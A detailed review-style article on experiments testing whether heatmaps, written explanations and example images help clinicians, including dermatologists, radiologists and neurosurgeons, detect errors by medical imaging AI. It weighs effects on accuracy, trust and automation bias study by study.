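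The standard model helped in both groups, but there is no good evidence that the heatmaps added anything to it. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without, a gap of 1.5 points, and the two intervals overlap for most of their length. A rough calculation that treats the two gains as independent puts the true gap anywhere between 2 points in favour of scores alone and 5 in favour of heatmaps. The university's article describes the gain without heatmaps as "only" 2.9 points, which implies that the heatmaps helped.

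The Hospitalist reports that most of the accuracy loss with the biased model came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. This fits the bias the team built in, since all three versions gave high scores to patients who might not have had the disease in question. It also suggests that the scores themselves swayed the clinicians, rather than general confusion from having an AI on the screen.

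### Why the wrong heatmaps were not enough of a warning

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. People unaware of this problem are probably slower to suspect it. But clinicians don't need to know about demographic bias to see that a highlighted collarbone is not evidence of pneumonia, and bias from an image filter isn't demographic. The figure shows that ignorance of bias was common, but it doesn't show that this ignorance caused the mistakes. A better test would warn a random half of the clinicians about biased models and compare the two halves, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their red message about bathrooms.

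Clinicians may also have needed more practice. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate, which is hard for someone seeing heatmaps for the first time in a survey. A later experiment by the same team, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), introduced its tool briefly, with a single example of a street photograph with scores for a car, a crosswalk and a pedestrian. Half the participants finished the whole survey, including nine patients, in about 20 minutes. Longer training might have helped in the 2023 study, but its six groups differed only in the bias and the heatmaps, so it did not test the effect of training.

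Another explanation is that a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Yellow on a collarbone, for example, doesn't show that the model was using bone density or age. This is a serious limitation for the image filter, which changes the whole X-ray, so no single spot would reveal it. It explains less about the age model, because the location alone was enough to discredit the score, and a clinician could have rejected it without guessing that the model was estimating age. Perhaps clinicians took the stray colours for imprecise drawing rather than a sign that the score was worthless, but accuracy figures can't show whether they did.

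Some clinicians may have noticed the problem but not known what to do about it. A model's bad reason for diagnosing pneumonia doesn't show that the patient is free of it. A clinician who ignores the score has only the symptoms, blood tests and X-ray, and clinicians using those alone were right 73% of the time. Even a heatmap that everyone understood would probably have raised their accuracy only back to about 73%.

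### Limits of an online survey with planted bias

Clinicians taking the survey could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague about an odd score, as they could in a hospital, and their mistakes could not harm a real patient. They were also younger than clinicians in general. According to The Hospitalist, the study concentrated on people who make treatment decisions, and other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better.

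The planted bias made it easier for heatmaps to help in one respect. The biased models always overcalled disease, so their errors came with heatmaps that clinicians could find fault with. A model that misses a disease gives it a low score, and this study showed no heatmap for low scores. Heatmaps shown under that rule would therefore not have helped Taib and colleagues' mammogram readers with the cancers that the AI failed to mark.

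In another respect, the test was harder than real use, because three biased cases are too few for anyone to spot a pattern. A doctor who used the age model for months might notice, even without a heatmap, that it diagnosed pneumonia in every patient over 80.

Biased scores were also far more common in the study than they would be in a decent product. On the study's estimates for clinicians without heatmaps, an AI would leave average accuracy unchanged if about one judgement in five involved a biased score, because the gain of 2.9 points on the other four fifths would cancel the loss of 11.3 points on that fifth. If biased scores were rarer than that, average accuracy would rise. But systematic bias affects the same group of patients every time, so patients over 80 could still get worse diagnoses than they would have without the AI.

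The baseline comes from only two cases per clinician, and its confidence interval is wide (68.3% to 77.8%). Those two cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain a little of the change in later cases. This doesn't affect the comparison between heatmaps and no heatmaps, because both groups went through the survey in the same order. The team submitted the registry entry in October 2023, almost nine months after the last participant finished, so the entry isn't proof that the researchers had fixed their outcomes before they saw the data. This is a minor worry because diagnostic accuracy is such an obvious outcome to choose here.

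### The editorial and a follow-up experiment

Khera, Simon and Ross wrote an editorial, *Automation Bias and Assistive AI* (2023), which *JAMA* published with the study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that they found the results concerning and expected time pressure, which many clinicians face, to worsen errors from automation bias. They also noted that automation bias may benefit patients when the model performs well, which is consistent with the gains with the standard model. The point about time pressure is plausible, but the study did not vary how long clinicians had.

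One objection to the 2023 study is that its errors were artificial. In the 2025 experiment, which had no heatmaps, the wrong advice came from a model's own mistakes. The researchers took 45 real patients, whose diagnoses came from averaging the ratings of at least four physicians, and had the model score each patient for the same three diseases. From the 135 scores, they selected 28 on which the model was right only about 10% of the time. This time they registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

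The 259 clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced the 28 scores with a message that the model "defers to you", a method known as selective prediction. The table covers only treatment decisions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
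| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the disease left untreated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the disease treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 points, close to the loss from the planted bias in 2023, although the two studies used different measures. Wrong advice therefore does harm even when the model is not absurdly biased. Missed diseases and false alarms both became more common this time, because a model's natural errors include both.

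Hiding the wrong scores stopped the needless treatment, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than clinicians without AI did, even though they had to confirm before continuing that a hidden score gave no information about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a hidden score to mean that the disease was absent, or that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. Even a helpful heatmap may not prevent this, because the most it can usually do is persuade a clinician to ignore a wrong score, and these clinicians never saw the wrong score. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI. That difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment probably was not.

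In the follow-up, clinicians who had used decision support tools before lost 9 points when they saw wrong scores, while those new to the tools lost 12. When the scores were hidden, the experienced group recovered completely and the others regained only 3 points. The team did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Physicians lost 10 points when they saw wrong scores, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18, so the apparent benefit of experience with AI may partly reflect medical training.

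## Specialists who gained confidence but not accuracy

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were not specialists in reading X-rays, and the heatmaps showed them only which area had contributed to a score. Specialists might benefit more from an explanation that names the features they look for. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* and tested it on 116 dermatologists. The explanations increased the dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the AI, but did not make them detectably more accurate.

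### An AI that lists a dermatologist's reasons

The task was to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a nevus, or ordinary mole, in magnified photographs. Chanda and colleagues argue that a plain heatmap doesn't show which feature the AI used. If it marks the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume the AI used that feature, when it may have used something else in the same place.

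The team therefore drew up a list of features that dermatologists already use. Grey patterns and thick branched lines, for example, suggest melanoma, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the correct diagnoses, marked these features on 3,611 images, and the AI learned to detect them. It diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma features.

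The explainable AI's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi it classified correctly, was 81%. An ordinary network that predicted the diagnosis directly reached 80%, so adding explanations did not reduce accuracy.

The explanation listed the features the AI had found and outlined in white the part of the image that contributed most to each one, according to Grad-CAM. Dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected the usual rainbow colours because the colours covered the lesion. The text also distinguished strong from weaker evidence for a feature. Because the diagnosis followed from the features by rule, the list accurately showed the last step of the AI's working, but not how the AI had detected each feature.

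### Three rounds with the same moles

The participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, and saw one of the 14 twice. They did this in three rounds at least two weeks apart. In the first round, they worked without the AI and marked the features behind each diagnosis. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation. The team did not tell them that the lesions were the same in every round.

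| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all lesions | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Average trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |

The AI's diagnosis clearly helped. Adding the explanation raised scores by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 people did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

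Because there were only two possible diagnoses, anyone who agreed with a wrong AI was wrong too. The share of AI errors that specialists caught therefore fell from 37.0% to 32.1% when explanations were added. The confidence interval for this change runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 11, so the study does not show that explanations hid errors, but it gives no sign that they revealed them. The rise in overall agreement with the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.009). If the AI was right on about 81% of the lesions, these figures imply that accuracy on its correct diagnoses rose from roughly 80% to 82%. That would be a small gain on many lesions and a larger loss on a few, as with the used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

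### How much confidence and trust rose

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. The average ratings in the table, which combine the paper's separate averages for lesions on which the AI was certain and uncertain, rose much less, by about a quarter of a point each, or 3.5%. The difference probably arises because the team calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages. Suppose a dermatologist's trust goes from 4 to 8 on one image and from 8 to 4 on another. These changes, a 100% rise and a 50% fall, average to a 25% rise, although the average rating is 6 before and after.

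The increases are therefore small, and because everyone saw the explanations last, familiarity with the lesions or the AI could account for part of them.

Trust depended heavily on whether the AI agreed with the dermatologist, averaging 7.55 when they gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. It did not depend on how certain the AI was, even when the display showed that certainty. In the third round, trust averaged 6.95 for lesions with strong evidence of at least one feature and 6.96 for lesions without such evidence. A dermatologist who used the certainty labels as intended would have trusted the AI less on the second group.

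The paper presents higher trust as a benefit, since clinicians are more likely to adopt a system they trust. Any benefit to patients depends on whether clinicians place the extra trust in the AI's correct diagnoses, and the agreement figures provide no evidence that they do.

### Sharing the AI's reasons

Because the dermatologists had marked their own reasons in the first round, the team could compare them with the AI's. It scored the overlap as

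overlap = 2 × shared features / (AI's features + dermatologist's features)

If two people each list two features and share one, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The average overlap was 0.27 between the AI and a dermatologist, and 0.28 between two dermatologists. The AI's reasons were thus about as close to a dermatologist's as a colleague's were, but dermatologists looking at the same mole often gave different reasons.

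The team expected people to trust the AI more when its reasons matched their own. When participants and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in their reasons was 0.087, so overlap explained less than 1% of the variation in trust. The correlation was stronger for melanomas (0.23) and slightly negative for nevi (−0.10). The team attributes the negative correlation to one label, "melanoma simulator", which describes harmless moles that resemble melanoma. One of the fourteen annotators had used this label for most nevi, so the AI gave it often, and many participants disagreed with it.

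Seeing the AI repeat their own reasons probably raised specialists' trust a little, at least for melanomas. If clear-cut lesions had just attracted both more overlap and more trust, overlap would probably also have correlated with trust in the second round, but it did not (−0.05) when nobody could see the AI's reasons.

People with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique of examining skin under magnification, gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely practised it had done best with the AI that gave no explanations, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. Perhaps a list of technical features helps only people who already use those features.

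### The eye-tracking study

The same group found a gain in accuracy in its next experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, first with the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. A webcam tracked the eyes of about 50 of them, and the other 25 wore a more precise eye tracker.

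Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or a little under half an extra lesion classified correctly per dermatologist. Individual results again varied widely, with 34 people improving, 20 getting worse and 22 not changing. Among the 25 with the wearable device, the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% was not statistically significant.

The team suggests several reasons for the better result: the new AI was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust during the task. Any of these could matter, but the difference between the two gains, 0.9 and 2.8 points, is also small enough to be chance. Experience made no difference this time, though the team measured it by years of practice instead of familiarity with dermoscopy.

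The second study makes a small benefit for average accuracy more believable, but it does not show that people got better at detecting the AI's errors. Among the 25 people with the wearable device, the number of diagnoses that matched the AI's rose from 342 to 355 out of 400, while the number that were correct rose by about 9. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these published counts imply that people followed correct advice in roughly 11 more cases and wrong advice in roughly 2 more. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that the gain came from accepting the AI's correct diagnoses more often.

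The eye movements fit this reading. With the plain AI, dermatologists made an average of 14 fixations when they agreed with it and 20 when they disagreed. With explanations, they made 17 and 23. But when the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the two rounds, so the explanations did not prompt a noticeably closer look at the AI's mistakes. The study did not measure trust and therefore cannot show whether the earlier increase would recur.

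### Neurosurgeons and radiologists

Neurosurgeons also benefited from an AI's prediction but not detectably from its explanation. Jin, Fatehi, Guo and Hamarneh reported this in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2024), in a study of doctors grading gliomas, which are brain tumours, by how aggressive they are. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such experiments by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), summarises the results. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap explaining the prediction as well. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps from noisy copies of an image to produce a cleaner one.

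The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap. The 0.8-point difference between the prediction and the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of an explanation, 31% became worse or were otherwise incorrect.

That proportion is less alarming than it sounds because the number of changes was probably small. A gain of 0.8 points over 875 readings is about seven more correct answers. If 69% of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and 31% did the reverse, about 18 changes would produce that gain. On this estimate, the heatmaps changed about one reading in fifty.

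A mammography experiment tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 cases each, with a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast, and deliberately made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong. One randomly assigned group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third had a heatmap and a list of attributes such as the shape and margin of the abnormality.

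Radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions whichever explanation they received. Other groups watched short videos about the strengths or weaknesses of AI, but these did not overcome the effect either. However, the pilot divided 92 people into small groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

A senior radiologist, rather than a model, drew the heatmaps over the areas most likely to be diseased. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one category, and readers could not tell from a highlighted area over a real abnormality that the AI had graded it slightly too high or too low.

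### Sonographers who responded differently

The average effect of an explanation is a poor guide to its effect on any one clinician. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each saw 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation. The model compared parts of each scan with parts of its training scans, so the explanation consisted of similar training images and heatmaps.

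The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when clinicians saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, though the second drop could be due to chance (p = 0.6). Some clinicians became less accurate with explanations. After explanations were added, one clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two others agreed with the model on every image, with and without explanations.

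Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The only useful signs were people's opinions of the explanations afterwards. Those who found them helpful tended to have improved (a correlation of 0.74), which suggests they had some idea of whether the explanations were helping. With only ten people, the true correlation could be much weaker. A hospital would also learn these opinions only after putting the system into use.

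Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their trust in the AI did not. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, although both changes could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some people trusted the model less because its explanations did not match how they estimate age by eye.

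The team also counted how often people relied on the model when its estimate was better than theirs and ignored it when it was worse. This share was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a significant difference. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, and with explanations people ignored better estimates more than twice as often as they followed worse ones. The results are therefore better evidence about whether people accept a good model's help than about whether they catch its errors. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers usually date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, not by eye.

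In a preprint on genetic syndromes, by contrast, explanations made experts' confidence match the AI's correctness slightly more closely. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 31 geneticists to see either an AI's predictions about photographs of faces or the predictions with heatmaps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. When the AI was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points with explanations and 0.06 without. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.41 points with explanations and 0.30 without. These differences are small, and the team did not show that they exceeded chance. Diagnoses were no better with explanations, and wrong predictions reduced accuracy by about 21 percentage points in both groups.

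Trust can also fall when the AI performs poorly. The radiographers and students in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* saw heatmaps and diagnoses from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and their trust declined over the study. All of them saw both, so the decline may be due more to the wrong diagnoses than to the heatmaps.

### The 2026 review of 51 studies

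Ud Din and colleagues looked for the same patterns across 51 studies of AI explanations for medical images, published up to November 2025. Their review doesn't include either melanoma experiment or the sonographer study, so it is largely separate evidence.

The reviewers graded each study's risk of bias with a five-question checklist, then adjusted the grade for size. A study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high risk however well designed it was, and one with ten to 19 could be moderate at best. They rated 31 studies as high risk, 13 as moderate and eight as low, which adds up to one more than the number of studies. The size rule is debatable, because a small study is imprecise but not necessarily biased. Still, about two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, too few to detect the modest effects in question.

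| What the study measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The figure for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction. A fair count would compare AI with explanations to AI without them.

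Heatmaps and other displays that score parts of the input appeared in 37 of the 51 studies, and clinicians generally liked them. In a survey of 97 clinicians, Grad-CAM heatmaps scored highly for clarity and trust. Even the opinion results call for caution, because the review cites a study of 31 geneticists, apparently Sümer and colleagues', as favourable to heatmaps, while the preprint describes users as sceptical of them.

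Results for decisions were weaker in the studies with low risk of bias. Besides the neurosurgeon study, the review describes one in which 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's chest X-ray readings and heatmaps during real work and did not change their diagnoses. That study cannot separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the AI's readings.

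The reviewers are more hopeful about two alternatives. Example-based explanations show similar cases, or show how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer. Concept-based explanations name medical features, as the melanoma system did. In the strongest example-based study, which randomly assigned 118 people, altered images scored higher than heatmaps on understanding, satisfaction and trust, but the participants were not medical experts. In a study of 16 readers, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both positive safety results came from one research group's studies of example-based designs, which had 16 and 10 participants.

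In the largest concept-based study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged the explanations useful in about three quarters of cases, but this rating is again an opinion. The most direct comparison between heatmaps and concept-based explanations comes from prostate scans. Ten radiologists in one study rated heatmaps and similar displays poorly, and in a companion study, also with ten readers, such displays did not improve lesion detection. Seven readers in a third study understood and trusted concept-based explanations and scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in other ways, so the type of explanation may not be the cause of the different results.

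The review's evidence against heatmaps also includes an experiment in which explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. But those explanations used concepts and typical examples, not heatmaps. The review left out experiments with a melanoma system that named concepts and an ultrasound model that showed examples. Neither experiment gave clear evidence that clinicians became better at catching the AI's errors.

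## Written explanations compared with heatmaps

Chanda and colleagues' melanoma system gave its reasons in words and outlined the places those reasons referred to, so their results can't show whether the words or the outlines affected the dermatologists. Other researchers have shown people the same kind of AI advice with different forms of explanation, to find out whether some forms make the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

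*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison. Doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI that explained its advice in text, with a heatmap, with both or not at all. They caught fewer of the AI's errors with text than with a heatmap, but they much preferred the text.

### One AI presented as four

The 85 participants ranged from medical students to radiologists in training, and most came from the UK or Romania. None was a specialist radiologist, but all had learned to read chest X-rays, and the researchers checked this with a short quiz. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI but would still benefit from its help.

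Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each version of the AI, and the order of the versions was random. The screen showed the X-ray, some background on the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases with every version. To keep participants motivated, the researchers doubled the pay of the top fifth.

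The researchers told participants that they were working with four different AI models, so that an impression formed with one version would not carry over to the next. In fact, the same network chose the finding every time.

Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps, and a language model wrote the text. The language model was trained on sentences from radiology reports in which radiologists had linked a finding to its evidence in the scan. It wrote each explanation after the network had chosen a finding, so it offered evidence for that finding whether or not the patient had it.

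The AI always suggested that something was present, so every piece of wrong advice was a false alarm. The experiment therefore can't show what effect explanations have when an AI misses a disease. Misses were the errors that caused the harm in Taib and colleagues' mammography study.

### Correct explanations of wrong advice

Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether each suggestion was right. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for factual correctness, meaning how accurately it described the X-ray. This is different from plausibility and from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model.

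Wrong advice can come with a largely correct explanation. When the AI suggested a disease that was not there, the radiologists rated how well the explanation identified features relevant to that disease. A sentence that accurately described a shadow in the lower lung might score well as an explanation of pneumonia, even if something else had caused the shadow.

The team rated 160 X-rays and selected 80, spreading the ratings as evenly as possible and leaving out cases on which the radiologists flatly contradicted one another. They then divided the explanations at the midpoint of the ratings and named the four combinations:

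| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

To estimate accuracy in each combination, Kayser and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + A + T + T×A + T×E + T×E×A + person + image

Here A is whether the advice was right, T is the version of the AI, and E is the explanation's rating. The last two terms account for some people reading X-rays better than others and some X-rays being harder to read. With the term T×E×A, a correct explanation can help when the advice is right and hurt when the advice is wrong, by a different amount in each version. Most of the accuracy figures in the paper are predictions from this model rather than simple percentages of correct answers.

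Explanations that were more factually correct made participants more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern was stronger for heatmaps, with or without text, than for text alone. Making explanations more factually correct therefore does not necessarily make the system safer, because a correct description of irrelevant evidence also makes a false alarm more believable.

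### What each format did to accuracy

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. Differences appeared when the team analyzed cases with correct and incorrect advice separately.

When the advice was wrong, participants using text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those using text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those using a heatmap alone. In 100 cases like these, 30 of them with wrong advice, participants using text alone would accept wrong advice about two more times. A gain of 2.7 points on the cases with right advice would offset the 6.2-point loss in average accuracy.

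Written explanations did the most harm when the AI's advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively correct. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. This is the study's best evidence that written explanations were worse than no explanation, since the 7.3- and 6.2-point figures compare them only with other explanations.

The same readiness to agree helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, people given text explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than people given heatmaps and 5.7 points more accurate than people given both. They seem to have followed the text largely regardless of its quality. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions.

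Heatmaps misled people in a different way, lowering accuracy by 4.9 points when a good one accompanied wrong advice or a poor one accompanied right advice. With text and a heatmap together, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, but that drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

When the explanation and the advice matched in quality, participants did best with both text and a heatmap. They were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation, though the paper elsewhere gives 4.3 points for what appears to be the same gain. Subtracting the reported figures gives a gain of only 1.8 points for a heatmap alone over no explanation, and the team does not claim that this gain was real. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps brought a similarly small and uncertain gain.

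Kayser and colleagues suggest that people combined the two kinds of evidence to work out when the AI was wrong. For example, someone who reads about a shadow at the base of the right lung can check whether the heatmap marks that place. But the experiment didn't record how people used the displays, and Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists also saw words and outlines together but didn't get detectably better at catching errors.

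The team made many comparisons, and some results were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The benefit of combining text with a heatmap remained significant when the explanation and advice matched. The evidence against text alone is weaker than the paper's phrase "severe overreliance" suggests.

The averages also depend on which cases were selected. Wrong advice generally came with less correct explanations, but the team chose X-rays that covered the whole range of ratings evenly. This probably made mismatches between explanation and advice more common than in ordinary use, so text with a heatmap might do somewhat better in a hospital than it did here. A doctor using it would still not know whether the explanation and advice matched in a particular case.

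### What the participants preferred

After the 80 cases, participants ranked the four versions. The table compares these rankings with participants' accuracy in the cases where explanation and advice matched. The 76.5% is from the paper, and the other accuracies are calculated from the differences reported there.

| | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked it first | Ranked it last | Accuracy when explanation and advice matched |
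|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 39% | 2% | 76.5% |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40% | 9% | 83.6% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14% | 48% | 77.3% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 7% | 41% | 79.1% |

If a hospital asked its doctors which version to buy, they would split almost evenly between text alone and text with a heatmap. But when the AI's advice was wrong, those two versions differed more than any other pair for which the team reports a figure.

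Participants also thought the model with heatmaps was, on average, 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were right equally often. They rated text best on all five qualities in the final questionnaire, including agreement with the statement "I trusted this AI". Compared with heatmaps, text raised trust but led people to catch fewer errors.

People's ratings of individual explanations were more informative. They rated explanations as more useful when they had answered correctly, and this was equally true of every format. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, so some participants apparently treated a bad heatmap as a warning. Ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern.

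Participants also took longer when they were given explanations. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a case with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent no longer on cases with incorrect explanations than on other cases, so incorrect explanations did not, on the whole, lead them to examine a case more closely.

The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. Nobody's health depended on the answers, but the bonus gave participants a reason to be careful that a busy ward might not. The participants were volunteers, and each used a given version for only 20 cases. Someone who worked with the text for a year might learn that its fluency is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is correct, or might stop reading it.

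### Marked regions and similar images

The kind of image used to explain AI advice can matter, as can the choice between images and text. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared AI advice that marked the relevant region of a chest X-ray with advice that came with similar example images. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, the 220 participating physicians included 132 radiologists, and the rest specialized in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight cases with a simulated AI assistant comparable in accuracy to experts.

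The type of explanation affected both how well the physicians diagnosed and how much they trusted the AI. Prinster and colleagues measured trust through behaviour as well as opinion, and they conclude that the explanations had these effects even when the physicians were unaware of them. This is a stronger reason to be cautious about questionnaires than Kayser and colleagues' rankings, because physicians can't report an influence they haven't noticed. Participants in the Kayser study could at least describe their preference for text, even if it was a poor guide to what helped them.

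In comments published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, advised developers to consider how each form of explanation might change reliance on the AI.

Different displays may also expose different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, researchers interviewed radiologists who had used several types of explanation while judging how far a cancer had spread. One type let them check individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but not check the AI's logic for classifying the cancer. The interviews show what radiologists thought they could check, not how many errors they caught.

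The effect of a written explanation also depends on its format. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning from a large language model (LLM). A list of possible diagnoses, a format they know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Lay people and primary care clinicians

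The effect of a written explanation may depend on how much the reader already knows. Orson Xu of Columbia University and his co-authors tested this with images of skin disease. Their paper, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, was published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a notice from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI).

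Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the experiments. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous. Primary care clinicians had the harder task of proposing which skin diseases an image might show. Both groups worked with and without AI, which gave its answer in one of four forms: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heatmap, or a plain-language explanation from an LLM.

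All four forms made the lay people more accurate on average, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. But they improved largely by deferring to the AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that wrong advice hurt their performance more than right advice helped it, and that average accuracy rose only because the team had trained very good models. With a weaker model, the same deference could have made them less accurate.

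People deferred most when given the LLM's explanations. These explanations also made lay people more confident in their wrong answers, and people found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague statement that a mole has an irregular border is hard to contradict because most moles are irregular somewhere.

Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in this way. They did best with the prediction alone, and the LLM's explanations improved their accuracy least. Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

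The clinicians' training is a plausible reason for their resistance to bad advice, but the two groups also had different tasks. On a hard task, people often get the answer wrong without any help, which leaves fewer correct answers for bad advice to change. The difficulty of the clinicians' cases could therefore also explain some of their resistance. A fair test of expertise would give both groups the same images and the same question.

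Kayser and colleagues' participants also had medical training, but written explanations still led them to accept the AI's errors. This may be because they saw the AI's advice at the same time as the X-ray. Zewe reports that people in the skin study deferred more to the AI when the explanation came before they had made their own diagnosis. The task may also matter, since Kayser and colleagues asked whether a suggested disease was present, while the clinicians in the skin study had to come up with diseases themselves.

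In the skin study, the people who deferred most to the AI were also the least accurate without it. Good advice could help them the most, but they were the least able to tell when the AI was wrong.

### Ratings and reading time

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports that half of its 33 participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Wagner and Schlippe call them physicians, although 15% were medical students. The participants saw X-rays with eight forms of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes drawn around the disease, written reports and combinations of these. They liked a box with a report best, but it still led to wrong diagnoses 32% of the time and partly wrong ones another 20%.

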